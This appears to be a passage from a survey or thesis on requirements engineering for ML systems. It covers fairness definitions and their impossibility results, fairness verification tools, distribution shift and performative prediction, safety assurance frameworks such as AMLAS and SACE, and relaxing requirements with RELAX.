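Demographic parity, equalised odds and equal predictive value are forms of *group fairness*. Written requirements usually allow some tolerance. Under the "80% rule", a US guideline on hiring, the hiring rate for a minority should be at least 0.8 times the rate for the majority. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) paraphrases such a rule as a number of job offers to women for every offer to a man. This paraphrase is correct only if equal numbers of men and women apply. An employer who hires 10% of 900 men and 10% of 100 women makes nine times as many offers to men and still satisfies the rule.

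In the last row, Ŷ(b) is the prediction the model would have made if the same person had belonged to group b, with everything that group membership influences changed to match. Suppose a woman has a low income because of a career break that she would not have taken as a man. Changing only the gender on her form may not affect the decision, but changing her income as well may reverse it. The bank therefore needs a causal model of how gender affects income, which it cannot confirm from the data alone. A related definition, path-specific fairness, lets gender influence the decision through factors that somebody has declared relevant, such as a college degree.

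### Individual fairness as a kind of robustness

The formula for individual fairness is the Lipschitz requirement from the comparison of robustness variants, with a different measure of distance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, also gives a looser form that is common in practice:

for all x and x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ τ

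For a fixed x, this is the "bounded change" variant of local robustness, and with τ = 0 the output must stay the same, as in the basic definition. For robustness, an engineer can base d on measurements of how much a sensor reading varies, but defining d for fairness requires someone to first answer a moral or legal question, such as whether an applicant with a career break is "similar" to one without.

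Many researchers count two people as similar if they differ only in a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as gender or ethnicity on which decisions should not normally depend. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and zero to five years of experience, which makes 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in gender. At a score of 1 and three years of experience, the network accepts the woman and rejects the man, which violates the fairness requirement. It also rejects a woman with the same score and five years of experience. The requirement allows this apparent mistake because the two women differ in experience, which is not a protected attribute.

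The requirement covers all applicants, so proofs that cover only inputs close to individual people are not enough. Treating the whole range of applicants as one neighbourhood does not work either, because a robustness verifier would then check whether everybody receives the same answer. Kim and colleagues instead compare the outputs for a set of women with those for the matching set of men, and split the sets into smaller ones when the comparison is inconclusive. They tested 32 networks with up to 10,000 hidden neurons and found unfair pairs in every one. The share of inputs they could prove fair ranged from 19% to 99.8%.

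Those shares are fractions of the possible combinations of attributes, not of people. One credit-risk network has over 435 trillion possible combinations, while its dataset describes 1,000 applicants. If the unfair combinations are common among real applicants, a network with a high certified share can still treat many people unfairly. Kim and colleagues note that their method could weight the combinations by how often they occur.

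A developer can also satisfy this version trivially by withholding the protected attribute from the model. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), Boetius, Leue and Sutter therefore consider this version insufficient. Other data can stand in for the missing attribute. For example, in 2016 Amazon's software excluded some African American neighbourhoods from a free-delivery service, although it did not use customers' ethnicity.

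### A loan model that cannot satisfy everyone

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, a and b, apply for a loan. Half of the applicants in group a would repay, and one in five in group b would. In both groups, the bank wants 80% of approved applicants to repay (equal predictive value) and to approve 80% of those who would repay (equal true positive rate).

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
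| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 400 | 160 |
| All approved, if 80% of them repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would default but get a loan | 100 | 40 |
| Would default, in total | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

The false positive rates follow from the other numbers. Someone who would default is four times as likely to get a loan in group a as in group b, so the model violates equalised odds. It also violates demographic parity, because it approves 50% of group a and 20% of group b. The bank could raise group b's false positive rate to 0.20 by approving 120 more people who would default, but then only half of that group's borrowers would repay.

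Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the general rule. With p as a group's base rate (here the share who would repay), PPV as the predictive value, and FPR and FNR as the false positive and false negative rates,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group a this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group b 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If PPV and FNR are equal across groups but p is not, FPR must differ, except in two extreme cases. A model that approves nobody who would default has an FPR of zero in both groups, and so does a model that approves nobody at all.

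Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, which Chouldechova summarises. A score is calibrated if, among people with a score of 0.7, 70% repay, and likewise for every other score. Suppose the scores are calibrated in both groups, people who would repay have the same average score m₁ in both, and people who would default have the same average score m₀. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its repayment rate:

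0.5 = 0.5 m₁ + 0.5 m₀
0.2 = 0.2 m₁ + 0.8 m₀

The only solution is m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, so the model predicts every case perfectly. The three conditions can therefore all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

A dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, followed this pattern. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova checked the records of 6,150 defendants in a Florida county and found that both claims were right. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates, the identity implies that if predictive values and false negative rates were equal, the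 false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Black defendants also had a lower false negative rate, which widens the difference.

### What no proof can settle

A proof can show that a model meets a fairness definition, or that no useful model meets two definitions at once, but not which people should bear the errors. For COMPAS, equal predictive value gives judges a rating that means the same for everyone, whereas equal false positive rates protect people who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. She does not use demographic parity for predicting reoffending, but considers it suitable for hiring or admissions, where the law may require equal proportions.

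*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a common threshold of 0.50, the groups' predictive values are close, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but their false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 makes the false positive and false negative rates almost equal across the groups. It also lowers the second group's predictive value to about 54%, which follows from Chouldechova's identity. Two people with a score of 0.40 then receive different decisions because they belong to different groups, which conflicts with individual fairness.

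Even a well-chosen statistic can mislead. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false positive rate can fall without helping the people wrongly detained. Suppose courts detain 100 of 400 defendants who would not reoffend, a rate of 25%. If the police arrest another 100 people who would not reoffend and the courts release them all, the rate falls to 20% (100 of 500). The original 100 people are still in jail, and 100 more have been arrested.

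The available data also limit the choice. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, so it can measure predictive value directly. It seldom learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it has to estimate the error rates used in equalised odds. Arrest records show whom the police caught, so if the police watch one group more closely, part of the difference in base rates comes from the policing.

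### How do teams choose?

Published guidance mostly leaves the choice open. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, examined blog posts, reports and technical articles that had not been peer reviewed. They ran four Google searches in July 2025, took the first 100 results of each, kept 65 documents and extracted 686 passages from them. Of the 78 passages that define fairness, 18 refer to non-discrimination or equal treatment and 18 to context or ethics. Only eight use statistical criteria such as equal true positive rates, and nine use other formal or causal definitions.

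Another 202 passages concern managing fairness during development. The largest group, 55, covers ways to reduce bias in training, while 14 cover requirements and policy. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that current efforts are mainly reactive. The passages are good evidence of what organisations publish but weaker evidence of what their developers do. The categories are also broad, so that a passage about doctors losing their skills through overreliance on AI counts as an effect of unfairness. The study also misstates the impossibility result, saying that fairness requires both a perfect algorithm and identical groups, when either would be enough.

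Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, start from a typical vague sentence, which says that a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". The sentence does not define fair treatment, and a lender can hardly ignore an applicant's finances. Ramadan and colleagues propose that a fairness requirement specify four things:

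- the people it protects
- the protected attributes
- the attributes whose use is justified even if it disadvantages a protected group
- the definition of fairness that applies

For the bank, the requirement might be: "Among applicants for personal loans who would repay, the approval rate for women shall be at least 0.8 times the rate for men; the model may use income and existing debts." A tester could use this requirement, although it needs two details that the list omits: a tolerance (0.8) and a way to find out who would repay.

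The position paper also explains why a requirement on one component may be too narrow. A bank may lawfully use nationality to score the risk of money laundering. If it passes that score to the model that sets credit limits, nationality influences the credit decision indirectly. Auditing for such effects can require sensitive personal data, and EU privacy law restricts its collection. Ramadan and colleagues plan to store legal and technical knowledge about fairness in a *knowledge graph* (a network of linked concepts) that would help engineers fill in requirement templates. They have not yet evaluated the idea.

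Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, studied whether a team's makeup affects which features it prioritises. They gave 27 pairs of software students a list of proposed features for a loan system. Three reviewers judged that eight features promoted fairness, eight threatened it and eight were neutral. One feature, for example, would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. Each pair rated every feature from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). In 13 pairs, at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+.

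| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful features rejected (rated 1), of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Helpful features given top priority (rated 4), of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Both combined, of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Errors (helpful rated 1, harmful rated 4) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The paper's title claims more than the study's design can support. The diverse pairs rejected more harmful features, while the others gave top priority to more helpful ones. The combined difference is less than half a feature per pair, and the team used only descriptive statistics because the sample was small. If every pair rated all eight harmful features, the reported averages imply that pairs in both groups gave top priority to about 1.4 or 1.5 of them, so the diverse pairs were no better at avoiding this error, the worst one. The team also waited until after the sessions to choose sexual orientation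 as the basis for comparison, because it divided the pairs into groups of similar size.

The reviewers had already decided which features were fair, so the experiment tested whether students agreed with them. It did not ask the students to choose between equalised odds and equal predictive value. A fuller process would include people who apply for loans, since the errors affect them.

### Proofs about a population

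Demographic parity concerns rates, so no single decision or pair of decisions can violate it. A proof therefore needs a *population model*, a probability distribution that describes who applies. In the satisfaction relation, this model belongs to D.

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduced FairSquare, the first verifier for such requirements. The tool treats the applicants a program would hire as a region in a space with one dimension per attribute. It fills the region with non-overlapping boxes and adds up their probabilities under the population model, which gives a lower bound on the hiring rate. Doing the same for rejected applicants gives an upper bound. FairSquare adds boxes until the bounds show whether the ratio between the groups' hiring rates is above or below the limit.

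An example from Bastani and colleagues shows how much a fairness result depends on the population model. Their program hires anyone who attended a top-five college or has more than five years of experience, and it does not use the applicant's gender. In the population model, college rank averages 25 for everyone, and experience averages 15 years for men and 10 for women. If the stated spreads (10 for rank and 5 for experience) are standard deviations, the program hires 97.8% of men and 84.5% of women. The ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.86, so the program satisfies the 80% rule. If women's experience averaged eight years, the ratio would be 0.75 and the same program would fail. The model is also crude, since it gives about one woman in 44 negative years of experience.

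Albarghouthi and colleagues observed this dependence when they tested FairSquare on 39 problems, which combined 13 small programs trained on income data with three population models. FairSquare solved 32, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. One decision tree was fair under the model in which all attributes were independent, and unfair under the two in which they were related. The first result was guaranteed, because sex cannot affect a program's decisions if it is unrelated to every attribute the program uses. Attributes are rarely that independent in real populations.

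Later tools are faster or handle larger models:

| Tool | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FairSquare (2017) | Proof with boxes | Neural networks with two inputs and up to two hidden neurons; no result within 15 minutes for three inputs |
| VeriFair (2018), by Bastani and colleagues | Random samples from the population model | A network with 16 million parameters in 697 seconds, with an error probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰ |
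| PV (2024), by Boetius and colleagues | Proof by branch and bound | A network with ten neurons and seven inputs in under 30 minutes; no result within an hour for eight inputs |

Sampling works well here because fairness concerns averages. A few unusual applicants hardly change an approval rate, whereas a single rare input can disprove robustness. However, the error probability of 10⁻¹⁰ covers only the chance of an unrepresentative sample. It excludes the chance that the population model is wrong, which is likely to be far greater.

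An audit that uses real records needs no population model, but it has to account for sampling error. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), a model receives a "certificate of fairness" when a statistical test finds no significant disparity. A model with a real disparity is therefore more likely to pass a small audit than a large one. If a model is wrong for 10% of one group and 22% of another, an audit of 50 people from each group gives a standard 95% interval for the difference of about −2 to 26 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the model would pass. With 500 people from each group, the interval is about 7 to 17 points, and the model would fail. Requiring the whole interval to lie within a stated tolerance would put the burden of proof on the developer.

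*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) suggests that a government agency could publish the population model, based on census data for example, and that organisations would have to test their programs against it. This would stop a company from choosing a convenient population, but the people who apply to a particular bank may differ from the residents a census describes. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) instead bounds the worst disparity over every distribution within a set distance of the observed data. This guarantee is more cautious, but somebody still has to choose the distance, for instance one large enough to cover people who apply after an economic downturn.

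### Who loses when the average improves?

Fairness requirements can reduce accuracy, though sometimes only slightly. Albarghouthi and colleagues modified two of their unfair programs to favour women. Both became provably fair under all three population models, but their accuracy on the training data fell from 79% to 76% and 78% respectively. The program with 76% accuracy reverses 15% of low-salary decisions for women at random, so two women with identical records can receive different salaries. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that the loss of accuracy is small when the protected attribute adds little predictive information to the other data, and large when it adds a lot.

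Conversely, an accuracy target can permit unfairness. Suppose a pedestrian detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians, and children make up 10% of the test set. If it misses 4% of adults, it can miss 34% of children and still meet the target. Bennaceur and colleagues found this kind of failure in simulation, where their braking system did not brake properly for some children. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a similar pattern in pretrial risk scores. The false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, even though a standard measure of overall accuracy was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.76 against 0.75).

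A model can also meet separate fairness requirements for sex and age but still disadvantage a group defined by both. If equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men apply to a bank for loans, and it approves all the young women and older men but no one else, it approves half of each sex and half of each age group, even though it rejects every older woman and every young man. Some training methods address this by repeatedly searching for the subgroup with the worst violation and adding a requirement for it.

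Robustness training can make a detector worse at finding people who are hard to detect. A detector might reduce each image to one number and report a pedestrian if the number exceeds a threshold. If empty roads score 0, children 0.3 and adults 1, a threshold of 0.15 is always right. But if the answer must stay right when the number shifts by up to 0.2, the threshold must be at least 0.2 for empty roads and below 0.1 for children, so no threshold works for both. If empty roads are more common than children in the data, training for the highest share of robustly correct answers will lead to a threshold that works for empty roads. Any threshold from 0.2 up to 0.8 gives the same share, and at 0.5 the detector misses every child, even in undisturbed images.

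This example shows how the harm can arise but not how often it does. The competition results for robust image classifiers don't show how often either, because they give only the average accuracy over ten classes, and some classes may have lost much more accuracy than others. A team that trains a pedestrian detector for robustness should therefore compare its miss rates for children, wheelchair users and people with different skin tones before and after that training.

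A fairness requirement for a detector should set a maximum miss rate for each group, based on the hazard, rather than require equal miss rates. If a detector misses 4% of adults and 10% of children, its developers could equalise the rates by making it miss 10% of adults too, but this would not help them meet a limit for children. Such limits are harder to apply to loans, where approving one applicant may use up money that another needed.

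## Where does this work assume that the deployment context stays fixed?

Engineers gather most of their evidence before a system goes into use. They evaluate the model on test sets, analyse hazards, verify the trained network and, for a lending system, estimate who will apply for loans. They then apply the results to later months and often to other places. This relies on the *fixed-context assumption* that the environment, users, model and requirements have not changed since the engineers gathered the evidence.

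Developers can assume a fixed context without stating it. *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned sensor that recognises electric arcs in a switchboard and triggers a circuit breaker. Its developers would train and test the model until it detects every known kind of arc well enough. But an arc's characteristics depend on the loads and the connected equipment, so they can change when parts age or a new load is connected, and they can differ if an identical sensor is fitted in another switchboard. When the developers choose the training and test data, they also fix the context in which the sensor can work.

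### What has to stay the same

| Requirement | What engineers assume stays the same | A change that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The ODD, and how often each condition in it occurs | A school opens on the car's route |
| Robustness | The set of disturbances | The camera lens ages |
| Fairness | Who belongs to each group, and each group's base rate | A bank starts to advertise to students |
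| All three | The model | The developers retrain it |
| All three | What stakeholders want | A city decides that robotaxis must pull aside for ambulances |

An operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions a car is designed to operate in but not how often they occur, so the car's risk can change while it stays inside its ODD. In Salay and colleagues' example, crowded scenes accounted for almost 90% of the calculated risk. In a town with twice as many crowded scenes, the calculated risk for the same detector would be nearly 90% higher.

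Robustness proofs guarantee a deployed network's answer only while real disturbances stay within the proven bound ε. A proof that the network gives the same answer for every input within ε of x contains no probabilities, so it remains correct wherever and whenever the network is used. But the disturbances may grow beyond ε. For example, the two-sensor braking classifier tolerates errors below 0.5 at the input (1, 0.5). If ageing raises the sensors' largest error from 0.3 to 0.6, the proof is still correct, but the car may fail to brake.

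A proof also applies to only one set of weights. Suppose retraining changes the classifier's score from 2x₁ − x₂ to 2x₁ − 2x₂. The classifier still outputs "brake" at (1, 0.5), so an ordinary test would show no difference, but the error it tolerates falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A component's role can also change while its weights stay the same. Heyn and colleagues note that carmakers can add functions by remote download, so a sensor may supply data to a function that did not exist when engineers wrote the sensor's requirements.

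Fairness results depend on who applies. In the hiring example from Bastani and colleagues, recruiting more young women could make an unchanged program violate the 80% rule.

### What a false assumption costs

On an icy road, the assumption about braking in D is false. The relation D, S ⊨ R is still true, because it only covers roads where D holds, but it gives no information about this one. The car may hit the pedestrian, or it may stop in time because it was travelling slowly.

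For error rates, it is possible to calculate how bad the result can get. Let P be the distribution of test cases, each consisting of an input and its correct answer, and let Q be the distribution in use. Their *total variation distance*, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. For any loss between 0 and 1,

average loss under Q ≤ average loss under P + TV(P, Q)

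Turning the test distribution P into the deployment distribution Q requires replacing a share TV(P, Q) of the cases, and each replacement can raise the loss by at most 1. If this distance is 0.1, a detector that misses 2% of pedestrians in tests can therefore miss up to 12% in use. It reaches 12% if one encounter in ten changes from a kind it handles correctly to a kind it always misses, perhaps on dark, wet streets that the test set left out. If the detector works as well on those streets as on the others, the change does not raise the miss rate.

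The bound gives little protection to small groups. If children make up 10% of pedestrians, a distance of 0.1 is enough to replace all encounters involving children. The miss rate for children could then rise from 2% to 100% while the overall rate stayed below 12%.

The distance is also hard to measure. Two sets of photographs with no picture in common are at distance 1, even if the same camera took both on the same afternoon. Engineers can compare simpler features, such as the share of night scenes, but this can only understate the distance between the full distributions. Two towns may have the same share of night driving but very different street lighting. For a failure budget such as the 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour in the lane-centring study, the bound is useful only if the distance is about as small as the budget, which no realistic amount of data could confirm.

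The loan model illustrates the effect of changing only the base rate. Suppose the repayment rate among 1,000 applicants falls from 0.5 to 0.2, while the model's true and false positive rates stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 400 | 160 |
| Would default but get a loan | 100 | 160 |
| Predictive value | 400/500 = 0.8 | 160/320 = 0.5 |

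The model is as good as before at telling the two kinds of applicant apart, but half of its borrowers now default.

One of the data scientists whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed said that most people do not realise that precision, another name for predictive value, depends on the base rate. He preferred *lift*, which is precision divided by the base rate. If 15% of a population belongs to the target group, and 60% of the people whom a model selects belong to it, the lift is 4. But lift depends on the base rate too. If the target group shrank to 5% of the population and the model's error rates stayed the same, the model would look worse by precision, which would fall to 31%, but better by lift, which would rise to 6.2.

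### Three kinds of distribution shift

Researchers classify shifts by which probabilities change. In the table, X is what the bank knows about an applicant and Y is whether the applicant would repay. The last column assumes the shift has the stated form within each group.

| Kind | Definition | Example | Fairness requirement that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) changes, P(Y ∣ X) stays the same | More students apply, but people with the same record repay as often as before | Calibration, if each score equals the applicant's true chance of repaying |
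| Label shift | P(Y) changes, P(X ∣ Y) stays the same | Fewer applicants would repay, but those who would have the same kinds of record as before | Equalised odds |
| Concept drift | P(Y ∣ X) changes | Interest rates rise, and people with the same record default more often | Demographic parity, if the mix of applicants stays the same |

The fall in the repayment rate from 0.5 to 0.2 was a label shift. If it had affected only one of two previously similar groups, equalised odds would still hold, but the predictive value would be 0.5 for the affected group and 0.8 for the other. A bank that expects a particular kind of change could consider this when choosing a definition of fairness. Demographic parity still holds under concept drift because it ignores repayment, so checking it would not reveal that more borrowers are defaulting.

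The kind of shift also depends on what information the model receives. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, mention models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. These models are highly sensitive to hospitals' admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. Suppose a full hospital admits only the sickest patients. If the doctors judge sickness by measurements that the model also receives, this is a covariate shift. If they judge partly by how a patient looks, the patients they admit die more often than earlier patients with the same records, which is concept drift. The model's accuracy could then fall even though no single measurement looked unusual.

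### When the system changes its own context

A deployed system can also change the people it makes predictions about. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis always stop, more of them may step out close in front of them, and data collected before deployment would not contain this behaviour.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied such effects in *Performative Prediction*. They write 𝒟(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A developer who keeps retraining chooses each new model to fit the data that the previous one produced:

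θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on 𝒟(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that result from its deployment gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough, and if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

In a simple example, a bank predicts a default rate θ for a group and charges more interest when θ is higher. The higher interest causes more defaults, so the actual rate is 0.10 + 0.5θ. The bank's first prediction is 10%, the rate in records from before it used predictions. When the bank acts on this prediction, the default rate rises to 15%. After retraining it rises to 17.5%, and further rounds bring it close to 20%, where it stays. If people responded more strongly, with a coefficient of 1.2 instead of 0.5, the successive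 predictions would be about 10%, 22%, 36%, 54%, 74% and 99%.

The stable outcome of 20% is perhaps the more troubling one, because the model looks correct. It predicts that 20% will default and 20% do, so comparing predictions with outcomes would reveal no error, even though half of the defaults occur only because the bank acts on the predictions.

Fairness requirements can have similar side effects. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models what a lending rule does to a group's credit scores after one round of loans. Borrowers who default lose more points than borrowers who repay gain. The paper shows that demographic parity and equal true positive rates can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the group's scores and on how they respond to repayment and default.

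The two-group loan example shows how the harm arises. In group b, 200 of 1,000 people would repay. Suppose repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150.

| Rule for group b | Repay | Default | Average change over the 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 160 | 40 | +6 points |
| False positive rate raised to match group a's | 160 | 160 | −12 points |
| Approval rate raised to match group a's (50%) | 200 at most | 300 at least | −30 points at best |

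Both changes bring the bank closer to a fairness requirement and make the group worse off. The bank could avoid this by lowering group a's false positive rate instead, if it could identify more of the people in that group who would default. The requirement does not determine which of these happens. The result also depends on the assumed points. A loan to someone with less than a two-in-three chance of repaying lowers that person's expected score only because a default subtracts twice as many points as a repayment adds. If the two numbers were swapped, the second rule would raise the average by 12 points.

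Liu and colleagues' model covers one round. In the next round, group b applies with lower scores, so the data that justified the rule no longer describe the applicants.

### Evidence from new places and later periods

In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after its vehicles drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Some had driven past signs that closed the ramp (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The incidents happened in San Francisco and Phoenix, but federal regulators said every recalled vehicle had the fault (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Waymo said its service on surface streets continued as normal.

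On 30 November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, again partly over closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars also failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

These recalls are only indirect evidence against the fixed-context assumption. A closure changes what a car may do on a road that is otherwise the same, so a description such as "freeway, daylight, dry" does not capture it. But roadworks are not new, and the software may have handled them badly from the start, so the recalls do not show that a failure rate measured in one place or period was wrong in another. They do show that one fault can affect thousands of cars that use the same software.

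In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the fairness of disease-detection models carries over to new data, mainly using chest X-rays from six datasets around the world. The models used demographic shortcuts, meaning that signs of a patient's age, sex or ethnicity influenced the diagnosis. Correcting for these shortcuts reduced the fairness gaps on data similar to the training data, but the models that best balanced accuracy and fairness there were often not the best on data from elsewhere.

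Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in the new settings, so developers can partly address the problem in advance. The comparison used existing datasets, and hospitals may differ in how they label disease as well as in their patients, so some of the difference in fairness may come from the labels. Even so, a hospital that buys a model with a fairness certificate from elsewhere has little reason to rely on the certificate before testing the model on its own patients.

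### Principles, notations or evaluations?

Many researchers would object that they never assumed a fixed context. The AMLAS guidance requires developers to monitor key assumptions about the system and its environment throughout operation, and to have a way of reducing the risk if an assumption fails. Vogelsang and Borg's four interviewees all considered monitoring essential and thought models need regular retraining. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) published templates for safety arguments, one of which covers adaptation and change over time. That template lists *defeaters*, or reasons to doubt a claim, so that engineers can address them. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for developing systems around an evolving assurance case, calls for moving some safety assurance from development to runtime. Bennaceur and colleagues treat D, S and R as all evolving.

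In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins state that engineers can demonstrate safety only in a defined context. This principle allows the context to change, since a team that has defined its context can at least notice when it no longer applies. They add that traditional systems rely on a person to react to unexpected events. Without that person, developers need more confidence that they understood the hazardous scenarios before operation began.

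The principles are therefore mostly sound, but the guidance leaves much of the work on changing contexts to others. In the AMLAS safety argument, developers who use formal verification must show that their assumptions about the system and its environment are valid, but AMLAS does not develop this claim. It refers readers to other guidance for evidence that the component remains safe in operation. Similarly, SACE's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life", but SACE covers only activities before deployment.

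Some work explicitly limits its scope. A white paper from the University of York (2022) considers machine learning only for specific tasks in a well-defined context. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) builds on SACE, which it describes as a method for "complex but known design domains".

SACE has a full stage on operation outside the intended conditions. In Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car meets a flash flood, and a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow has to determine when sleet becomes snow. Developers must show that the system recognises the boundary in time and has a strategy for minimising risk beyond it. They can build in a margin, for example by setting a wind limit of 12 km/h for a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h.

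This stage deals with conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), but not with changes in how often conditions occur inside it. A car in the town with twice as many crowded scenes, for example, never leaves its ODD. The SACE guidance also acknowledges that the analysis covers only conditions that somebody has thought of.

The fallback can also assume that a human driver is ready to take over. In an AMLAS example, a car measures the light level and returns control to a human driver when it gets too dark. According to the SACE guidance, a driver can take around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At the highway speed in the lane-centring study, the car travels 1.1 kilometres in that time. A robotaxi may have no driver to take over.

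The notations neither require a fixed context nor do much to prevent people from assuming one. An engineer can write an assumption into a formula, but its position matters:

(G daylight) → G (pedestrian_close → F≤2 brakes_applied)

G ((daylight ∧ pedestrian_close) → F≤2 brakes_applied)

Under the first formula, a single dark moment in the run removes every obligation to brake, including those in daylight. The second formula removes the obligation only while it is dark. Neither requires the car to behave safely in the dark, so the engineer has to add a rule for that, such as one that makes the car stop.

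Changes in how often conditions occur are harder to express. A VNN-LIB query specifies a network and a range of inputs, but not how often those inputs occur. The lane-centring template has a field for the context, but none for the date of the evidence or how common each condition was. When a tool checks a probability written in FRET's notation, the environment's probabilities come from a separate model, which someone has to keep up to date.

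The assumption is strongest in the evaluations. Even Bennaceur and colleagues, whose framework is designed for changes in every part of the satisfaction relation, demonstrated it in a driving simulator, where the researchers decide what can vary. VNN-COMP tests verifiers on fixed networks with fixed queries. Giray (2020) reviewed 141 studies in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*. Testing was by far the most popular topic, but even there engineers had only prototypes and proposals with weak experimental support. He called for experiments and case studies, ideally in industry. His review ends in 2020, so it does not cover any later improvements.

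Researchers who varied the context often found that their results changed, as FairSquare's verdicts did with the population model and Hu and colleagues' limits did with the image collection. Such comparisons can be made without a live deployment. For example, a bank with ten years of records can train a model on the first five, fix a fairness requirement, and check whether the model still meets that requirement in each later year. This works better for predictive value than for equalised odds, because the records lack outcomes for people the bank rejected. It also cannot show how applicants would have responded to the new model.

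## How can requirements be revised after a failure or a change?

A failure shows that D, S and R do not fit together, and engineers can change any of the three. If a car fails to detect a child in fog, they can improve the detector (S), restrict the car to clear weather (D) or accept a lower standard in fog (R).

Much of the groundwork for revising requirements comes from research on *self-adaptive systems*, which change their own behaviour while they run. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) describes two ways to let these systems adapt. Engineers can set general objectives and constraints and leave the rest to the system, or they can specify where it may relax an individual requirement.

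### Marking what may bend

*RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2009) introduced a language for marking which requirements a system may relax. Engineers ask whether each requirement, written as a "shall" sentence, must always hold. If so, it is an *invariant* and stays as it is. If not, and if uncertainty in the environment could make it impossible to meet, they add an operator such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE or AS MANY AS POSSIBLE. They do not have to list every alternative in advance, so the system can adapt in ways nobody foresaw.

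Langford, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *MoDALAS*, apply the language to a vehicle that must detect obstacles within 10 metres. The relaxed version has four parts:

| Part | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The system SHALL detect obstacles AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO 10 metres | Marks the number that may bend |
| ENV | Location of obstacle | Names the property of the world that matters |
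| MON | Obstacle detection system | Names what the system can observe |
| REL | System detects obstacle | Links the observation to the property |

An optional field, DEP, lists other requirements that the change affects.

RELAX gives such sentences a meaning in *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Suppose engineers set the degree to 1 for detection at 10 metres and have it fall linearly to 0 at 6 metres. Detection at 8 metres then satisfies the requirement to degree 0.5. Read literally, the RELAX operator also lowers the degree for detection at 14 metres, although earlier detection is safer.

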